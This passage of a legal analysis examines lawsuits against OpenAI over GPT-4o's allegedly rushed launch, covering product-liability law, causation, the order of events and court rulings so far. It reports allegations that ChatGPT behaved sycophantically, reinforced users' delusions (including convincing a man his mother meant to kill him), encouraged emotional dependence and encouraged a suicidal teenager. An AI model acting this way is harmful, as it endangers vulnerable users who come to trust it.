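The answer in Raine is still OpenAI's most detailed known response to the allegation. Lawyers who asked for one judge to hear the California cases told the Superior Court of California that they expected OpenAI to raise the same defences in all of them. Judge Murphy's February 2026 order made OpenAI's request for a pause unnecessary and stopped both sides from arguing over whether the complaints were legally sufficient until a new judge took over. The proceeding had grown to 33 cases by 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), but OpenAI does not appear to have given a fuller public account of the launch in any of them.

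A federal case in San Francisco concerns a man named Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself. The plaintiff, Lyons, alleges that ChatGPT convinced Soelberg that his mother was trying to kill him, Courthouse News reported. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, had already sued over the same events in state court.

On 10 March 2026, OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the Lyons case, arguing that it duplicated the state proceeding and would waste court resources, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case* (2026). It later argued that the two cases need only be "substantially similar", even if the state court would not resolve every issue, according to MLex's *OpenAI files reply in support of dismissing US product lability claims* (2026). The judge rejected the argument in April 2026. The dispute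 was about which court should hear the case, so OpenAI did not need to defend GPT-4o's launch.

OpenAI made its newest substantive arguments in suits over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. In September 2026 it told a federal court in Florida that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, it asked the court to dismiss three suits, arguing that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product.

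The arguments about crime would be less useful against the Raines, because Adam was the user, nobody else committed a crime against him, and OpenAI had received months of his messages. The argument that ChatGPT is not a product matters more, because design defect claims usually require a product. If a court in the GPT-4o cases accepted that argument, the Raines could lose their strict liability claims, which don't require them to prove carelessness. They could still pursue negligence claims, and evidence of rushed testing might then matter more.

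OpenAI has said even less about testing in response to the states. The eight attorneys general who sued in October 2026 make a broader version of the GPT-4o allegation. They accuse OpenAI of moving from one model release to the next with too little safety testing, despite warnings from whistleblowers, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded by pointing to ChatGPT's current parental controls, break reminders and protections for different ages, Xinhua reported. The company added that "no system can be perfect" and that AI policies should apply to the whole industry, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*. These responses don't address whether OpenAI tested its earlier models enough.

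Florida sued OpenAI in June. In September, its attorney general asked for an order to halt ChatGPT's development and said OpenAI could not properly regulate its own technology, according to Walker and Lotz (2026) in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*.

### Statements outside court

OpenAI published *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) on the day it answered the Raines' lawsuit. In it, the company expressed sympathy for the family and promised to handle mental health-related cases with "care, transparency, and respect". It also said the Raines' original complaint contained "selective portions" of Adam's chats that needed more context. OpenAI had quoted a limited amount of sensitive material in its public filing and given the court the transcripts under seal.

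On 17 December OpenAI added that the family had chosen to keep only some of the transcripts sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision on what to make public. The fuller record may help show whether either side quoted Adam's chats misleadingly, but it cannot explain why OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, because Adam did not start using ChatGPT until that September.

In its statement of 27 February 2026, OpenAI asked people to "reserve judgment", saying that the first filings in a case often leave out important circumstances. It also said plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court they planned to file new cases. Neither this statement nor the November one names GPT-4o or discusses its launch.

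### Changes to ChatGPT

OpenAI has been more forthcoming about new safeguards. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that OpenAI responded to the first suit in August 2025 by saying its goal was to be helpful and not to hold people's attention, and by announcing plans for parental controls. The company was also exploring a way for teenagers to name an emergency contact.

OpenAI introduced the parental controls that September and also began rerouting conversations in which users showed acute distress to its reasoning models. Parents can receive safety alerts and limit how their children use ChatGPT. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which combines stronger safeguards with parental controls.

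Parental controls help only if a parent knows about the account and sets them up. They would not have helped Zane Shamblin, Joshua Enneking or Joe Ceccanti, who were all adults. In February 2026, OpenAI said it would soon let adults choose a "trusted contact" whom ChatGPT can notify when the user may need support. This is closer to what those families say was missing, but users have to choose the contact in advance, and the most isolated may have nobody to choose.

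OpenAI also said in September 2025 that it was building a system to estimate whether a user is under 18, and it began rolling it out in January 2026. The system makes the company partly responsible for noticing that a user is a child, whereas the terms OpenAI cites against Adam leave that to users and their parents.

OpenAI's most far-reaching step was to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, which removed the model that the plaintiffs call defective. OpenAI did not mention the retirement in its litigation update two weeks later. Companies routinely retire old models, so the retirement is not an admission that GPT-4o was unsafe. The new safeguards help the plaintiffs more because they show that OpenAI could build such protections, though not that it could have done so by May 2024.

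### What OpenAI has denied and conceded

OpenAI's general denial covers all six claims in the allegation, but its more specific responses vary:

| Claim | Specific response | What OpenAI has said |
|---|---|---|
| It moved the launch to beat Google | Denied | Only its own safety and readiness processes determine release dates |
| It cut safety testing short | Conceded in part | A staff representative called the timing "squeezed", but OpenAI denies cutting corners and says GPT-4o passed mental-health testing |
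| Altman overruled safety staff | Not addressed | It has not said who asked for more time or who refused |
| Staff warned about sycophancy and manipulation | Not addressed for May 2024 | It has acknowledged that some testers had doubts about the April 2025 update |
| It designed GPT-4o to create attachment | Denied, though it concedes the risk | It says it does not aim to hold people's attention, but it acknowledged the risk of emotional reliance in August 2024 |
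| These choices caused the harm | Denied in Raine | It cites Adam's full chat history, earlier risk factors and misuse of ChatGPT |

OpenAI's silence on Altman's role and the alleged warnings is not an admission. Lawyers often advise clients to say little while a case is open, and the plaintiffs have not yet named a specific warning for OpenAI to rebut. But if no one warned Altman about sycophancy before the launch, OpenAI could easily say so publicly, and it does not appear to have done so.

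## What a rushed launch would prove in law

California law doesn't recognize a claim for releasing a product too early. If the Raines proved that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o, they would still have to show how the rush supports one of their claims, such as design defect, failure to warn or negligence. Haste matters a good deal to negligence but hardly at all to design defect. It could cost OpenAI the most when a jury considers punitive damages, but only if the company's leaders knew of the danger the families describe.

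### Whether ChatGPT is a product

Strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, applies only to products. OpenAI's filings in the coordinated proceeding call ChatGPT "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

The closest precedent is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used the chatbot app Character.AI. The company argued that strict liability could not apply because the app was software, not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. A federal court in Florida rejected that argument on 21 May 2025. The court treated the app as a product, but only for alleged defects in its design, not for the ideas expressed in it, as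 Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025) explains.

Character.AI also argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive what the chatbot wrote. The judge let the company assert its users' rights but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In July 2025 she refused to let the company appeal early.

The judge was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she assumed that the mother's factual allegations were true. California courts don't have to follow her ruling. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) quotes a Politico writer who called it a "Big Tobacco Moment" for AI, which overstates its importance.

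Courts in California have differed on how to decide whether social media is a product. In *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), a state court dismissed a negligent design claim because Facebook connects its users and is therefore "more akin to a service than a product". Later that year, in its *Order granting and denying in part* (2023), which covered five of the plaintiffs' eighteen claims, a federal court considered separately whether each disputed function was a product, rather than classifying whole platforms. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes Garcia as applying the same reasoning to a chatbot.

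This approach would suit the Raines. Memory and a limit on how long someone can chat are both functions that OpenAI built. Sycophancy is harder to classify because it appears only in the words of the replies, so a court could treat it either as a result of training or as expression. The launch date isn't a function, so proof of a rushed launch would not help to show that ChatGPT is a product.

National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that this issue will decide the case if a court accepts OpenAI's label. That is probably too strong, since a company can be careless in providing a service. But *Jacobs* shows that a court might also dismiss negligence claims that depend on a defective design.

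### Design defect

A plaintiff in California can prove a design defect in either of two ways, which the state's Supreme Court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978):

- **Consumer expectations:** the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect when using it in a foreseeable way.
- **Risk against benefit:** the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, and the defendant then has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The jury considers how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design would have cost in money and usefulness.

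Neither legal test depends on how long the company spent testing the chatbot. A design can be defective or safe whether the company tested it thoroughly or rushed it out.

Under the first test, the Raines could say that no parent expects a homework tool to discourage a child from confiding in them. OpenAI could reply that a language model is too complicated for this test, which the Supreme Court limited in 1994 to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience.

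The second test may therefore matter more, and it puts much of the burden of proof on OpenAI. The Raines could point to the updated GPT-5, which clinicians found safer than GPT-4o in conversations about suicide. OpenAI could reply that it didn't know how to build that model while Adam was alive. That reply wouldn't apply to simpler measures, such as reminders to take a break, which didn't require a new model.

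National Law Review suggests that lawyers may also struggle to say which part of the design was defective and what should have replaced it. It quotes Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, who wrote that nobody knows precisely why a generative AI system chooses certain words over others. But the Raines mostly criticise decisions that people made, such as giving ChatGPT a memory. A jury can also compare the replies of two models without knowing how either produced them.

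### Failure to warn

For a strict liability claim, the Raines must show that OpenAI knew about a risk, or could have known about it from the best scientific knowledge available at the time, and did not adequately warn users. A negligence claim depends on whether a reasonable company would have warned them.

A defendant's knowledge has to concern the specific risk at issue. The Lyons case concerns a man who killed his mother and himself. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that federal judge Richard Seeborg wrote in April 2026 that failure to warn depends on what the defendants knew or should have known, and that the risk of the man's violence towards himself might differ from the risk to his mother.

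That reasoning weakens much of the Raines' evidence about the launch. Neither Jan Leike's complaint about OpenAI's priorities nor the disputed score for political persuasion shows that the company knew GPT-4o could deepen a teenager's despair.

The Raines have better evidence from after the launch, when OpenAI wrote about emotional reliance in its August 2024 system card. OpenAI could say that the card was itself a public warning. The Raines would also have to show that a clearer warning would have changed what Adam or his parents did.

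Hurried testing could even help OpenAI slightly, because the company would have known less about the model's sycophancy. The "could have known" standard limits that advantage. Anthropic had a test for sycophancy by 2022, so OpenAI would find it hard to argue that nobody could have discovered the problem.

### Negligence

Haste matters most directly where the jury has to decide whether OpenAI took reasonable care. The single week of final tests, the staff's objections and the six months that testers recalled having for GPT-4 would all be relevant. The employee who said OpenAI "basically failed at the process" would be a valuable witness.

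A plaintiff would have to show that OpenAI's carelessness contributed to the harm. OpenAI could admit that it rushed its tests for hacking and biological weapons and still deny that it was careless about users' mental health.

The Raines' better argument is that OpenAI failed to build any tests for sycophancy and emotional reliance. That argument doesn't depend on a rushed launch, because OpenAI had eleven months between the launch and Adam's death to create those tests, when it was no longer racing to beat Google's May 2024 event.

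Bernard and Hendrix explain that the state attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about the safety of its products, including to parents. If OpenAI told the public that it tested its models thoroughly, evidence of hurried tests could help show that this was misleading. The states could make that argument without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

### Punitive damages and Altman's own liability

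Punitive damages are meant to punish the defendant and are awarded on top of compensation. California requires "clear and convincing" evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, a higher standard than the other claims require. Malice includes a despicable act done in conscious disregard of other people's safety. To win such damages from a company, a plaintiff must usually show that an officer, director or managing agent committed, authorised or approved the misconduct.

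A tight schedule would not normally be enough. The Raines would have a much stronger case if they could prove that someone told Altman GPT-4o might harm vulnerable users and that he released it anyway. They have produced no public evidence of such a conversation. The reported request for more time suggests that leaders knew the tests were hurried, but it does not show that they knew users might die.

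The April 2025 update would make a better case for punitive damages, because OpenAI admits that it released the model despite some testers' unease. That evidence is more useful to people who were harmed after the update than to the Raines. Even for those people its value is limited, because a tester's feeling that the model seemed slightly off is hardly a warning about suicide.

A chief executive is not liable for everything a company does wrong, but can be liable for taking part in the wrongdoing or directing it, so the allegation that Altman "personally overruled" the safety staff is important to the claims against him. In the only detailed account of a refusal to delay the launch, Mira Murati told the teams that the date could not move. If she made that decision alone, the Raines would lose much of their case against Altman over the launch, though OpenAI would still be responsible for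 her decision.

### Using later safety changes as evidence

Plaintiffs will want to tell a jury that OpenAI could have added its later safeguards, such as parental controls, much sooner.

California's Evidence Code stops plaintiffs from using later precautions to prove negligence. The rule exists partly so that companies don't put off repairs for fear that the repairs will be used against them in court. But the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the rule does not apply to strict liability for a defective design. In a negligence claim, plaintiffs may still be able to use a later change for another purpose, such as showing that a safer design was possible.

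The Raines could therefore use the parental controls as evidence that ChatGPT's design was defective, but generally not as evidence that OpenAI was careless. If a court decided that ChatGPT was a service and dismissed the strict liability claims, the Raines would find this evidence harder to use.

Federal courts are stricter because their rule also bars plaintiffs from using later changes to prove a design defect or the need for a warning. Plaintiffs can still use those changes to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes its feasibility. Lyons may therefore face limits that the families in state court do not.

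A change counts as "later" only if it came after the harm the lawsuit is about. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update in late April 2025, after Adam's death but before the killing of Suzanne Adams that August. The Raines would have to deal with the rule if they used the withdrawal to prove negligence, but the bank representing Suzanne Adams's estate would not. The bank could argue that by August OpenAI had known for months that the model could reinforce harmful beliefs.

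### The order of events

Adam's case covers less than a year, but OpenAI changed both the model and its written rules during that time.

| Date | Event | Time after launch |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o | None |
| September 2024 | Adam starts using ChatGPT regularly, for schoolwork | About 4 months |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's software flags two or three of his messages a week for self-harm, according to his parents | About 7 months |
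| 12 February 2025 | OpenAI revises the Model Spec | 275 days |
| Late March 2025 | OpenAI has the version of GPT-4o known as GG | About 10 months |
| 11 April 2025 | Adam dies | 333 days |
| 24 April 2025 | OpenAI begins releasing the sycophantic update, HH | 346 days |

The HH update cannot have caused Adam's death, because OpenAI released it 13 days after he died. This is easy to miss in short accounts of the case. For example, Edelson PC's *The attorney who's been ahead of big tech for decades* correctly notes that OpenAI explained its withdrawal of the update "less than three weeks after" Adam's death, but a reader could easily assume that he had used the withdrawn version.

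GG is a more plausible influence, because employees also called it sycophantic and Adam may have used it in roughly his last two weeks. It cannot have started his crisis, since the flags began months earlier.

The February revision came 58 days before Adam Raine's death. Training can lag behind the written rules, so OpenAI may not yet have trained the model on the new text. The Raines would need training records to show that it had.

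### What "substantial factor" means

Under California law, the Raines have to prove that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in Adam's death, not that it was the only cause. A substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and it must be more than remote or trivial. Conduct generally does not count if the same harm would have happened without it.

This helps the Raines with their design claim, even if Adam's suicidal thoughts began before he used ChatGPT. The messages are direct evidence of what ChatGPT told him.

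Suicide also complicates negligence claims. Under *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court decision, a defendant can be liable if their carelessness left someone unable to resist the impulse to suicide. If the person could still control the impulse, a court may treat the suicide as a separate cause that ends the defendant's responsibility. OpenAI could therefore argue that Adam made his own decision. The Raines could reply that encouraging a suicidal boy is dangerous because he might act on it, and that OpenAI had written rules against such encouragement.

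A history like Adam's won't be an issue in every case. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced a suit over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died after three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. His family's lawyers say that he had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause. If so, OpenAI could not easily blame an earlier illness, though the family would still have to prove that the conversations contributed to his death.

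### Whether longer testing would have changed anything

The launch claim is harder to connect to Adam's death than the design claim. A delay alone would probably have made no difference. If OpenAI had waited two months, until 13 July 2024, GPT-4o would still have been available before Adam started using ChatGPT that September. The extra time would have mattered only if it had led OpenAI to change the model or cancel the release.

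To show that, the Raines would have to prove several things in turn. The testers would have used the time to examine emotional reliance, and would have found the danger. OpenAI would then have fixed it, and the fix would have survived the later updates. Suppose a jury thought each of these four steps was 80% likely, given that the earlier ones had happened. The probability of all four would be:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

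That is below the 50% the Raines need to exceed in an ordinary civil claim, even before the jury considers whether safer replies would have saved Adam. The percentages are invented, and juries do not usually reason this way, but several steps can each be likely and still be unlikely to all be true.

OpenAI's best answer is that spending more time on the tests it hurried would not have exposed this danger. The company also kept changing GPT-4o after launch, so a fault in the version Adam used in 2025 may have come from one of those changes.

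The Raines' best answer is that the launch began a period of carelessness that lasted until Adam died. On this view, OpenAI put a humanlike chatbot on sale without properly testing how people might come to depend on it, saw signs of attachment, and kept updating the model without adding those tests. Any fault in the original design could have carried over into later versions. A jury may also have little sympathy for a company that chose not to run a test and then says nobody can know what the test would have found.

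The Raines' answer is persuasive as a claim about the whole year. But it makes the timetable of May 2024 less important, because OpenAI could have failed to do the tests afterwards even if it had rushed nothing that spring. On the evidence now public, OpenAI has the stronger argument about the launch itself. The Raines' case is stronger when they focus on how ChatGPT behaved in 2025.

### What courts have decided

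As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI rushed GPT-4o, whether the model was defective, or whether it caused a death. The rulings so far mostly concern where the cases should be heard and who should run them.

The first was Judge Stephen Murphy's order of 3 February 2026, which brought the California cases together. Murphy barred new motions over discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, until a new judge took charge. Where discovery had already begun, he told the parties to keep trying to settle any disputes about their responses, according to the Superior Court of California.

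On 13 April, Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal suit in the Lyons case while the state case over the same deaths continued. OpenAI had accused the plaintiffs of "forum shopping", or seeking the most favourable court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Seeborg found that the state case might not settle the federal one. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the state suit is mainly about the mother's killing and the federal suit about her son's suicide.

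Lyons alleges that OpenAI "rushed through or ignored" its safety procedures before launching GPT-4o, but Seeborg did not decide whether that was true. He criticised OpenAI's lawyers for repeatedly misstating the law on when a federal court should give way to a state court.

On the same day, San Francisco judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep a man's ChatGPT account suspended until 6 May. The man's former girlfriend alleged that he had used the chatbot to harass her and that it had fed his delusions about her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The temporary emergency order concerned access to the account rather than the testing of GPT-4o.

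The coordinated proceeding then moved slowly. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported that lawyers at a July hearing said the number of suits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more. Swift wrote that the litigation could last for years.

By 4 August, Judge Ethan Schulman had approved a plaintiffs' leadership team of four lead lawyers, a liaison lawyer and a six-member committee. He warned them to work together "without undue disagreement or delay", according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation* counted 19 coordinated suits after that order. The total reached 33 by December.

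Schulman does not appear to have ruled on whether the complaints are legally sufficient, ordered OpenAI to hand over particular documents about the launch, or set a trial date. Discovery could change the case more than any ruling so far. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, in National Law Review, predicts that the plaintiffs will ask for internal safety evaluations, red-teaming records and messages about product plans. It infers from the claim of "sycophantic design" that they are confident of finding proof that OpenAI knew about the problem. But the families make their allegations about the launch upon information and belief, which suggests they hope to find that proof more than they expect to.

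A federal court in Florida may rule on some of the legal questions first. OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss suits over the Florida State University shooting, arguing in part that ChatGPT is not a product. The widow of a man killed in the attack has replied that the company cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A decision in Florida would not bind the California judge, but both sides in the GPT-4o cases would probably cite it.
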